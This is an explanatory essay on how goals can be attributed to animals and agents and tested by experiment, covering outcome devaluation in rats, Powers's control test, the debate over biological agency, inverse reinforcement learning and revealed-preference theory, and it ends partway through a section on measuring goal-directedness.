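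Approaching food doesn't establish the desire condition either. A well-fed animal may ignore a bowl it would have run to when hungry, but hunger could act directly on a built-in tendency to approach food, without the animal evaluating anything. Heyes and Dickinson point out that evolution makes behaviour look rational in the animal's normal surroundings, whatever mechanism produces it. An experimenter therefore has to test the animal in abnormal surroundings to find out whether it is acting on a belief and a desire.

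### Making the food worthless

The best-known test for goals in animals is outcome devaluation, which has three stages. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first successful version that used illness in 1981.

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. With no lever available, the rats eat pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several such pairings they eat far fewer pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and the same injections at separate times, and keeps its appetite for them.
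3. The lever returns, and the experimenters count presses, but pressing no longer delivers any pellets.

The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats, although pressing had never made them ill. Adams and Dickinson also trained rats with two kinds of food, one that the rats earned by pressing and one that arrived whatever they did. They then made some rats ill after the earned food and others after the free food. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods in the same box, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box can't explain the difference.

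The test for whether a rat is pressing for food gives it no food, so that it can't learn during the test what pressing brings. If a press still produced a pellet, a rat with an aversion to the pellets would get something nasty each time it pressed, and would soon press less even if it had no idea beforehand what pressing would bring. Without pellets, rats with and without the aversion all eventually stop pressing, so the test has to be short. Any early difference between the two groups must come from combining two things that the rats learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad.

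A rival theory, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, predicts no difference between the two groups. It holds that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. The rat presses because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing, and it doesn't need to know what pressing is for. The pellets were still pleasant when they strengthened the connection, so an illness days later shouldn't weaken it. Equal pressing by the two groups would have counted against the claim that rats press to get pellets.

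Later experiments show how specific the goal can be. Rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sucrose solution. After the experimenters let them fill up on one of the two, the rats pressed less on the lever that used to deliver it. Sluggishness is unlikely to explain this, because it would affect both levers. In other experiments, thirsty rats made several responses for drinks that differed only in a minor flavour. They made a response less often after its flavour was paired with illness, and more often after its flavour was paired with sugar. These results show that the taste was part of what the rats were working for, because only its value had changed, and not the value of quenching thirst or of the noise the liquid made as it arrived.

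These tests can also produce false negatives. Heyes and Dickinson describe one involving rats that had learned, while hungry, to perform an action that got them sucrose solution. An experimenter might expect thirst to change how much the rats want the solution. If they behave as before when thirsty, she might conclude that they weren't acting on a desire. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson found that the rats' behaviour does change when they go from hungry to thirsty, but only if they have previously had sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they apparently don't know what the solution is worth to them when thirsty.

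Allen and Bekoff had also raised the Duhem problem. Heyes and Dickinson accepted it, and said their conditions had practical value rather than logical force. The thirsty rats show how a revised background assumption can itself be tested. If the rats did not yet know what the drink was worth, a few drinks while thirsty should change the result, and they did.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

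Devaluation leaves the link between pressing and food alone and changes the value of the food. *Contingency degradation* does the reverse. Blaisdell (2008) reviews both as ways to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Psychologists often measure the strength of the link by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever and no chance in any other second. The difference between these probabilities, ΔP, is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second when the rat *doesn't* press. Food follows pressing as often as before and tastes the same, but ΔP is now 0. A rat that presses to get food has no reason to continue. On a simple reading of the law of effect, the rat should continue anyway, because food still follows its presses and still strengthens the connection between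 stimulus and response.

Rats press a lever less when free food makes pressing pointless, but free pellets also fill them up and keep them busy at the food tray, which could explain the drop. Experimenters therefore usually train rats to perform two actions that earn different foods, then give away only one of the foods. Fullness and distraction should reduce both actions about equally, while a rat that knows which action produces which food should mostly give up the action whose food is now free, as rats tend to do.

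A harsher version of the test cancels the food whenever the animal acts, as the experimenters did with the pigeon. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting out of habit, but it may also want the food and be slow to abandon an action that has worked hundreds of times. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence of habit.

### When the goal stops mattering

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The heavily trained rats soon stopped pressing when the lever produced pellets again, so they had learned to dislike the pellets but hadn't used that knowledge earlier. Dickinson concluded that practice had turned the action into a *habit*, a response that the lever and its surroundings trigger regardless of the food's current value. Some pressing had survived devaluation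 even in the earlier experiment, and he suspected that this was habitual too.

Dickinson later suggested that this happens because a rat that presses quickly and steadily for weeks almost never finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses the evidence that pressing makes a difference. An experiment with young children supports this. Some could choose between two actions that each played a different cartoon clip, while others had only one action available at a time. The two groups performed the actions equally often. The children then watched one clip until they were tired of it. Those who had been able to choose switched to the action that played the other clip, while the rest chose both actions equally.

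Practice alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit. In one group of overtrained rats, pressing a lever no longer depended on the value of its reward, but pulling a chain still did, although the rats had practised both every day. Rats that had practised a sequence of actions for 60 days were, on an overall measure, as sensitive to devaluation of the reward as rats with 20 days of practice. Rats that could earn food by pressing a lever during a tone formed a habit if food was available during every tone, but not if it was available during only half of them.

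The effect of overtraining has been even harder to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory. Four laboratories then ran a joint preregistered study, with methods and predictions fixed in advance, and found no statistical evidence that more training made people's behaviour more habitual. Exploratory analyses suggested that the effect of training might depend on how stressed people are, but because this pattern was found after the fact, it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

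Even apparent successes are open to doubt. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test used to support earlier claims about human habits, adding other measures of what the participants knew. They consistently knew things about the outcomes that could have guided their seemingly habitual responses. Continuing to respond after devaluation therefore isn't enough to show that a person was acting without a goal. People do have habits, such as driving to an old address by mistake, but an hour of pressing keys may be too little practice to rival years of driving.

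### Does insensitivity refute every goal?

After 500 rewarded lever presses, some of Adams's rats kept pressing for pellets they wouldn't eat. If such a rat still remembers what the lever does, its behaviour counts against the claim that it is pressing to get pellets, but not against the claim that it has some other goal. It might be pressing because it likes the click of the feeder, or to check whether the lever now delivers something better.

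An experimenter can disconnect the feeder to silence the click and see whether the pressing declines. She can't do this for every goal that someone might suggest, so the case for habit has to rest on the habit theory's own testable predictions. If the lever and its surroundings trigger the pressing, it should survive contingency degradation as well as devaluation, and it should weaken in an unfamiliar box even if the food and its link to pressing are unchanged. If a rat stopped pressing as soon as the click disappeared, that would count against the theory.

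A person's behaviour could serve more alternative goals than an animal's. A participant who keeps pressing a key for a worthless token may want to follow the instructions, or to finish quickly. A single stretch of behaviour can also be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. People who can press a key freely tend to press in bursts. In one experiment, devaluing the reward affected the presses within a burst but not how often people started one, which led the experimenters to suggest that starting was a habit and continuing was goal-directed. If that is right, some of a person's presses are aimed at the reward and others are not.

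### Powers's test for a controlled variable

Devaluation suits goals that an animal reaches again and again, such as getting a pellet. Many of the things that animals seem to aim at are quantities that they keep steady, such as body temperature. For these the American control theorist William Powers developed a different test, which he described in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. The investigator

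1. guesses which variable the animal is controlling,
2. applies a disturbance that should change the variable,
3. calculates how much it would change if the animal did nothing to oppose the disturbance, and
4. compares this with the change that actually occurs.

If the variable changes about as much as predicted, the animal isn't controlling it. If it changes far less, the investigator tries to find out how the animal cancels the disturbance and which sense it uses to detect the variable. Blocking that sense should end the animal's control of the variable.

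In an invented example, a rat earns all its food by pressing a lever. It presses 400 times a day for 50-milligram pellets, so it eats 20 grams. The experimenter then halves the size of the pellets. If nothing controls the rat's intake, it will still press 400 times, and its intake will fall by 10 grams. Instead, it presses 760 times and eats 19 grams. The fall is 1 gram, a tenth of the predicted amount, so something is controlling its intake.

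Halving the size of the pellets doesn't show whether the rat is controlling the weight of its food or the energy in it, because both are halved. To separate them, the experimenter can use full-sized pellets in which half of the food is replaced with indigestible fibre, which halves the energy but not the weight.

| Disturbance | Presses if intake isn't controlled | Presses if weight is controlled | Presses if energy is controlled |
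|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Half-sized pellets | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Full-sized pellets, half fibre | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 100 free pellets a day | 400 | 300 | 300 |

A rat that pressed about 800 times for the pellets with fibre would refute the claim that it controls the weight of its food. The last row also shows why contingency degradation needs a second food. A rat that regulates its intake will press less when it gets free pellets, even if it hasn't noticed that pressing now makes less difference to how much food it gets.

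The calculation in step 3 has to include everything other than control that could limit the change. A marble in a bowl moves less when pushed than a marble on a flat table, but a physicist who knows the bowl's shape can predict how far it will move. Because the marble moves as predicted, the test classifies it as uncontrolled. A motorised cart that made the same movements on a flat track would contradict a prediction based on its weight and friction. Powers's test can therefore distinguish the cart from the marble when their movements look the same, but only if the investigator already knows which passive forces act on them. An investigator who got the bowl's shape wrong could mistake the marble for a control system.

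### Does "agency" add anything that can be tested?

Some biologists think that even organisms without nervous systems can have goals. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021) proposed an "agency perspective" on all organisms. They defined a goal as a state that a system reliably tends to reach or maintain by responding adaptively in a range of conditions, and hoped that studying agency would fill gaps left by gene-centred explanations.

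In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that claims about organisms determining themselves are either untestable or restate ordinary questions about which causes matter at which scale. In one of their examples, someone who says that a wound heals because the organism pursues the goal of healing can't add or remove this agency to see what difference it makes, and can't predict when healing will go wrong. To show that a whole yeast cell, rather than some part of it, controls a process, an experimenter would have to disturb the cell without disturbing any of its parts, which is impossible, and disturbing a part is standard biology.

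They also object to defining goals by persistence and plasticity, because death would then count as a goal of multicellular organisms, which tend towards it from many starting points and despite many disturbances. They accept that bodies do things that promote survival, but explain this by natural selection and feedback mechanisms.

This seems right as an objection to "agency" as a general cause of behaviour, since "the rat pressed because of its agency" leads to no prediction about pellets. But DiFrisco and Gawne also hold that investigators have good evidence for attributing goals other than fitness only where they can ask the subject about its mental states. Adams and Dickinson's rats couldn't report anything, and fitness doesn't explain why an animal that has learned to dislike one food presses less for that food and not for another. The experimenters had an independent way to change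 the supposed goal, and their prediction could have failed, so being able to question the subject is helpful but not required.

Sultan told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that widespread agency is a testable hypothesis, and that the critics had misunderstood the proposal, which involves no conscious desires and nothing beyond physical processes. Okasha was less convinced. He said that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. If that is all the word means, experiments showing that organisms have agency would only confirm what both sides already believed.

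In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses the critics of a category error. He argues that agency, like photosynthesis, is a phenomenon to be explained by mechanisms, not a rival to such explanations. He also argues that the charge of untestability applies to explanations based on adaptation. A fox's behaviour would count as adaptive whether it chased a hare or stayed with its cubs, so adaptation by itself predicts neither.

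Ball is right that an evolutionary explanation leaves open what this fox will do today. His comparison with photosynthesis is less helpful, because biologists can say what would show that a cell isn't photosynthesising, but they have no agreed measure of agency. Henry Potter, who is sympathetic to the idea of agency, told Quanta Magazine that developing such measures would be the main way to make the idea scientific.

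Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, come closest to supplying tests. They insist that experimenters have to disturb a system to find out what problems it can solve, because observation alone can't establish its abilities and philosophical arguments can't rule them out. In one of their examples, newts with extra sets of chromosomes have much larger cells than normal. Their bodies and organs would also be larger if nothing compensated, yet the newts develop with the normal size and shape. This is in effect Powers's test, and the result is good evidence that development regulates size.

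DiFrisco and Gawne could accept that result and call it feedback. Levin and Resnik would answer that researchers find such results by thinking about goals, and that a goal exists wherever goal-based methods give good prediction and control. Researchers can check this for a particular tissue by comparing those methods with a purely chemical account of it. Levin and Resnik's programme as a whole is much harder to check, because they also judge it by the discoveries it leads to, and they say this kind of success takes decades to see.

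Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position between the two camps. They propose asking what would happen to a thing if it were moved to a random place in its normal environment. A honeybee colony would typically carry on living and reproducing, so it is a candidate for having goals. A heart would not, so any goal belongs to the animal whose heart it is. The answer can be checked, but it concerns whether something can sustain itself. It doesn't identify a goal, and Bourrat and Barron don't claim that it does.

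They also allow biologists to talk about the purposes of things that fail the test, as a shorthand or a source of hypotheses, as long as this doesn't mislead. Biologists once thought worker bees exist to serve their queen and raise her offspring. Later research found that the workers collectively control her instead.

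## Can every behaviour be explained by some goal?

When biologists changed their minds about worker bees, they replaced one purpose with another. As the example of the coffee machines showed, someone determined to find a purpose can always do this. How much this weakens a claim about goals depends on which goals and beliefs an investigator is willing to consider.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

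Computer scientists call the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. They usually write the goal as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state the agent can be in, and the behaviour as a *policy*, which gives an action for each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

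Suppose a cat can be in the kitchen or the hall, and each minute it either stays or changes rooms. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let K and H be the rewards for a minute in each room. Starting in the kitchen, the cat collects K every minute. Starting in the hall, it collects H once and then K every minute. The two starts differ only in the first minute, so the cat's policy is optimal if and only if

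K ≥ H.

This refutes every reward function that makes the hall the better room, but not K = H = 0, on which the cat doesn't care where it is. Every policy then collects zero and none is better than any other, so this reward function fits whatever the cat does.

Goals that the agent can't affect also fit any behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a stone that craves cheese. Since the stone can't move, lying still is as good a way to get cheese as any other open to it.

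Now suppose the cat paces back and forth all day. Going from the hall to the kitchen requires K ≥ H, and going back requires H ≥ K, so the only reward functions that fit are those with K = H. As long as rewards attach only to rooms, a pacing cat can't have any goal except indifference. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that avoids this limit by attaching utility to actions and the whole history before them:

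U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy is to take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The pacing cat now gets 1 unit of utility every minute, and would get less if it did anything else. The same construction works for a robot that constantly twitches, or an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Shah concludes that being able to describe a system as maximising utility is no evidence that it is goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him about what follows for advanced AI, but describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Constant twitching doesn't seem to make any outcome more likely except more twitching.

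An observer must already know what the cat does after every history to write down Shah's function. Someone who has only seen the cat on weekdays can't use the function to predict what the cat will do on Sunday. Noble's list of situations has the same weakness, because it made the same predictions as a goal only once it was complete.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

So far we have assumed that the cat is good at getting what it wants. Dropping that assumption too makes the problem much worse, because the same behaviour can then fit opposite goals. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose and doing it skilfully.

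Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. A cat that settles in the kitchen can therefore be described as having any reward function, given a suitable planner.

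| How the cat chooses | What it is rewarded for |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for what it actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what it actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what it does, whatever the reward | Nothing |

Any sensible description of an agent as pursuing a goal has a counterpart with the opposite goal that predicts the same behaviour. Let p be a planner, R a reward function, and −p the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the rational agent that wants something behaves exactly like the anti-rational agent that wants the opposite. Watching the agent in more situations can't show which description is correct, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation.

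Scientists usually deal with an excess of theories by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description, and show that this doesn't work here. Given any description that fits, a program can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the descriptions in the table. So each of these is at most a few lines longer than the *shortest* description that fits. The mirror image of a sensible description is also only slightly longer than the original, since the program only has to reverse two signs. (All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Somebody could rig a language to favour the right answer, but would have to know the answer first.)

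They also argue, without proving it, that the description most people would accept is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, people offer more or less for goods after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This means that a general preference for simplicity can't reveal what anyone wants, however much data we have. It is less of a problem for the experiments described earlier. If somebody swapped the two rooms' contents, a cat that wanted the food in the kitchen would move to the hall. So would a cat that wanted to avoid the food but always chose the opposite of what it wanted. Under both descriptions, the experiment shows that the food affects what the cat does. It doesn't show whether the cat wants the food, as with Compagno and Zennaro's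 two smokers, and that matters a great deal to anyone trying to help the cat.

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. Investigators can state such assumptions explicitly. Some researchers allow only specific biases, such as short-sightedness, and infer these together with the person's preferences. Suppose a man who says he is dieting eats cake whenever a waiter offers it. He might want to be thin but be short-sighted, or he might simply want cake. Both explanations fit his behaviour so far, but if he has to order a week ahead, the first predicts that he will decline the cake and the second that he will order it.

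### Trading beliefs against goals

An investigator can also keep attributing a goal to an agent by changing the beliefs they attribute to it, for example by supposing that the customer who paid the empty machine hadn't read the notice. Even if an agent is perfectly rational, its choices may not be enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a woman chooses a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow over one that pays £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain is more likely, or she may sell ice cream and need the money more on a wet day. The figures in this table are invented, and the value of each bet is its probability of paying times what the money would be worth to her.

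| | Probability of rain | Worth of £10 if wet | Worth of £10 if dry | Value of rain bet | Value of dry bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rain | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Needs money when it rains | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If larger stakes are worth proportionally more, the two women will make the same choice from any set of bets on the weather. Similarly, for any rational bettor, an investigator can halve the probability attributed to a state, double the value attributed to everything that happens in it, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, without changing the predicted choices.

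More bets of the same kind will never distinguish between these explanations, but insuring the woman's takings against rain might. £10 would then be worth about the same to her in either weather, so she should be indifferent between the bets if she had chosen rain because she needed money on wet days, but should keep betting on rain if she expects it. This test assumes that the insurance doesn't change her opinion of the weather, which seems reasonable.

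### What fits a system when beliefs are free too

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which beliefs and goals one can consistently attribute to a system when both are unknown. They suppose that an observer knows how the system would respond, step by step, to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer invents an environment that the system might believe it is in, including a hidden signal that marks success. Attributing this belief and goal to the system is permissible if its behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, which need not resemble the real one.

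Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if success in the imagined environment doesn't depend on what the system does, all behaviour is equally good. Requiring the behaviour to be *uniquely* best rules out this attribution, but McGregor and colleagues prove that the requirement excludes only systems that behave randomly. Any deterministic system passes, because we can attribute to it the belief that the slightest departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A random system fails, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well. The requirement therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other deterministic systems.

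Their framework also shows how an observer can describe part of an agent's goal as a belief. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and has a 90% chance of doing so at the first step. If it succeeds, it moves to place X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it moves to place Y, where action B would bring its first. It can't tell the two places apart, so it should take action B, even though it is probably in X. An observer can say that the agent updates its beliefs by the usual rules of probability but also assumes that it hasn't yet succeeded. Or the observer can drop this strange assumption and rewrite the goal so that a second success never counts. The behaviour is the same under both descriptions.

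McGregor and colleagues find that the permissible attributions for one system can be of very different kinds. Classical theories of utility allow several descriptions of the same preferences, but these differ only in simple ways, such as the units of utility. McGregor and colleagues regard the wider variety as a strength, since Dennett thought of the intentional stance as something an observer chooses. But they acknowledge that their framework doesn't show which attributions are better, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on an agent's memory and computing power. As it stands, the framework shows that consistency is much too weak a test.

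### What two shopping trips can refute

An example from economics shows how a mild restriction on goals can make claims about them testable. Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee. One week tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and she buys one tea and two coffees. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys two teas and one coffee.

| | One tea, two coffees | Two teas, one coffee |
|---|---|---|
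| First week (tea £1, coffee £2) | £5, bought | £4 |
| Second week (tea £2, coffee £1) | £4 | £5, bought |

Each time, the bundle she didn't buy was cheaper. If she always prefers more to less, no utility function can explain this. In the first week she could have had three teas and one coffee for her £5. Writing u(tea, coffee) for the utility of a bundle, her choice implies that

u(1, 2) ≥ u(3, 1) > u(2, 1).

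In the second week she could have had one tea and three coffees, so

u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3) > u(1, 2).

These contradict each other, so two observations have refuted infinitely many goals at once, without anyone having to list them. The refutation requires the assumption that she prefers more, since a shopper who was indifferent to everything might have bought anything.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 exactly when such a refutation is possible. Suppose that a shopper bought bundle x when y cost no more. Then she has revealed that x is at least as good as y for her, and such comparisons can form chains. Afriat's theorem states that a utility function that always prefers more fits a finite set of purchases if and only if no chain leads from x to y when she bought y at prices that made x strictly cheaper. Equivalently, one must be able to find a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for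 each purchase i such that, for every pair i and j,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle j at the prices of purchase i − cost of bundle i at those prices).

For the shopper, both differences in cost are −1, so the conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive.

The theorem also shows that purchases like these can't refute the assumption of diminishing returns on its own. If they fit a utility function that assigns higher value to more goods, they also fit one that does so with diminishing returns.

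The refutation depends on the usual auxiliary assumptions, here that the shopper's tastes were the same in both weeks and that she didn't buy the extra tea for a guest or take its high price as a sign of quality. Someone could also insist that tea this week and tea last week are different goods, and then her purchases could never conflict. Even passing the test may mean little. If both prices had halved in the second week and she had again spent £5, nothing she bought could have contradicted her first choice.

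*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* applies the same idea to plans. It concerns an agent in a world without chance, and assumes that only the final state can have value. For example, a cat might stay in whichever room somebody puts it in. If it stays in the kitchen when it could have ended up in the hall, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. If it also stays in the hall when it could have ended up in the kitchen, the two rooms must be equally good. More generally, a policy fits no goal except indifference exactly when its choices contradict one another in chains that link all the final states.

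The result no longer holds if rewards along the way are allowed, because one can again reward the agent for whatever it does. The result also depends on what counts as part of the final state. If the description includes only which room the cat is in, the pacing cat has no goal, but if it also includes a pedometer reading, the cat may be trying to make that reading as high as possible. An investigator has to decide before watching the cat whether pedometer readings belong in the description.

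### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the agent's environment can identify its reward function far better than one who only watches. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour leaves a reward function uncertain. The first is that some reward functions differ only in scale and offset, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The second is that some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the agent's present environment but would lead to different behaviour in others.

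One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less. Moving the walls can settle this. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, it must value y, and we can estimate roughly how much from its choices.

If the experimenter can control where every action leads, a short procedure identifies the rewards of all states to any desired precision.

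1. Put the states into pairs and let the agent choose, for each pair, in which state to remain. Drop the losers and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between remaining there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. Adjust α by halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. On a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the state is then worth 1 − α.

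The experimenter can test many states in a single environment, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With a hundred states, the experimenter would need about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to measure the rest to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh point out that no real experimenter has that much control, so they also simulated an agent in a ten-by-ten maze where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misestimated the value of at least one square by more than 5. Using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was effective.

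Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that the agent understands each environment and acts optimally in it, so it can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror images. It also can't rule out indifference, since an agent with constant rewards might behave in any way, including as if it had a goal. Amin and Singh therefore promise a correct answer only for agents that aren't indifferent. If an agent tossed a coin at every choice, the procedure would still produce a detailed set of values. A sensible check is to offer some choices that form a circle. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and then C over A can't have a goal that ranks any of these states above another.

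### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

People often want to know what an agent will do in surroundings where nobody has been able to test it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far the agent's past behaviour determines the answer. Their assumptions are generous to the observer. The agent always makes the decision it expects to be best, the observer can see the utility it maximises, and the agent's beliefs about the results of each decision were correct in the environment where it was observed. But the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks those results come about.

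In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the old environment, 40% of patients had normal blood pressure. B worked for all of these patients and A for half of them. The new patients all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The AI may believe that they will all respond like the old patients with normal blood pressure, which would make B the obvious choice. Or it may believe that the 60% who would not have normal blood pressure without the drug might respond differently.

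| The AI's model | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

Both models agree with everything that happened in the old environment, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. If nothing else is known about the patients, the observer can rule out A exactly when

P(normal pressure and cured, given B) + P(normal pressure and not cured, given A) > 1.

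Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 90% of the old patients had had normal blood pressure, with the same success rates, the sum would have been 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the AI would have had to choose B whatever it believed about the remaining 10%. So a prediction is safe when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Observing the agent in further environments can only narrow the range of possibilities. Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out if the agent knows that something has changed but nobody has specified how.

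The same happens if the agent is maximising something unrelated to the utility the observer sees. If the two are closely related, the observer can still narrow down what the agent might prefer, though less than before.

One of their results directly concerns the intention to be fair. They say an AI has this intention if, by its own model, a person's outcome would have been just as good had the person belonged to another group. If one group's outcomes average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI could believe that belonging to the other group would have changed that average by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average, this range includes zero and has a width of 1. Behaviour of this kind can therefore never show that an AI intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it is even close to being fair.

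Amin and Singh's experimenter avoids these difficulties because the agent knows exactly how each new environment works. Bellot and colleagues' observer knows the agent's goal but has trouble working out what the agent believes about situations it hasn't met.

### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger?

Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese only if it can eat it today. Adding a condition to a description of a goal always gives a narrower goal, and they doubt that there is a general way to tell which one the mouse has. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

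Experiments can separate many of these cases. For example, an experimenter could put the original piece of cheese at the far end of a maze and something else nearer to the mouse, first another piece of cheese and then some bread.

| Supposed goal | Other cheese nearby | Bread nearby |
|---|---|---|
| This piece of cheese | goes to the far end | goes to the far end |
| Any cheese | takes the nearby cheese | goes to the far end |
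| An end to hunger | takes the nearby cheese | takes the bread |

The mouse must be able to tell the two pieces of cheese apart and know that bread is just as filling. Feeding the mouse beforehand would be a worse test, because a mouse that ignored the cheese when full might eat cheese only to end its hunger, or it might like cheese but only when hungry. The experiments that gave rats flavoured drinks avoided this problem.

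Experimenters can test finer distinctions in the same way, by separating the protein from the rest of the cheese or by making the mouse wait. There is always another condition to add, but this doesn't make the answers depend on the observer. A mouse that walks past cheese to reach bread didn't have cheese as its goal, whoever is watching. An experiment identifies a group of goals that would produce the same behaviour in every situation tried so far. Predicting what the mouse will do in a larder that contains only cheddar doesn't require knowing whether it wants cheddar or any cheese.

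Two different descriptions can be true in exactly the same situations. McGregor and colleagues give the example of believing that a jar holds seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. No arrangement of biscuits makes one true and the other false, so nothing a mouse did with the jar could show whether it wanted seven biscuits or a number of biscuits whose square is 49. A child's behaviour might show the difference, since a child who wanted seven biscuits but hadn't yet learned about squares might well turn down a closed jar labelled "The square of the number of biscuits is 49".

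## How is the degree of goal-directedness measured?

Any behaviour fits some goal, so finding one that fits a mouse's behaviour is no evidence that the mouse is pursuing it. A more informative test is whether assuming the goal predicts what the mouse does better than a rival description with no goal in it. This follows Dennett, who thought we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. Assuming a goal can improve predictions slightly or a lot, so goal-directedness measured this way is a matter of degree.

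A yes-or-no test can also depend on how someone draws the causal graph. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) discusses an algorithm by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that detects whether a causal model contains an agent. Given a model of a mouse looking for cheese, the algorithm detects an agent only if the model includes extra variables for the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones, although the models with and without them are essentially the same.

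### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of an object that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A *device* reacts to what is in the square ahead and to the direction of its own last move. An *agent* wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes the best move towards it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed path if the object is a device, and M_g its probability if the object is an agent. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

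P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The observer knows neither the agent's goal nor how often it makes mistakes, so M_g is an average over the four goals and over every error rate ε from 0 to 1. Suppose the object makes T moves, each of which is the only best move towards the red balloon. An agent that wants that balloon does this with probability

∫ (1 − ε)ᵀ dε = 1/(T + 1),

which the observer divides by four because there are four possible goals. The observer doesn't know the device's habits either. In each new situation, its four possible moves start with a probability of ¼, and a move that it repeats in that situation rises to ⅖, then ½, and so on.

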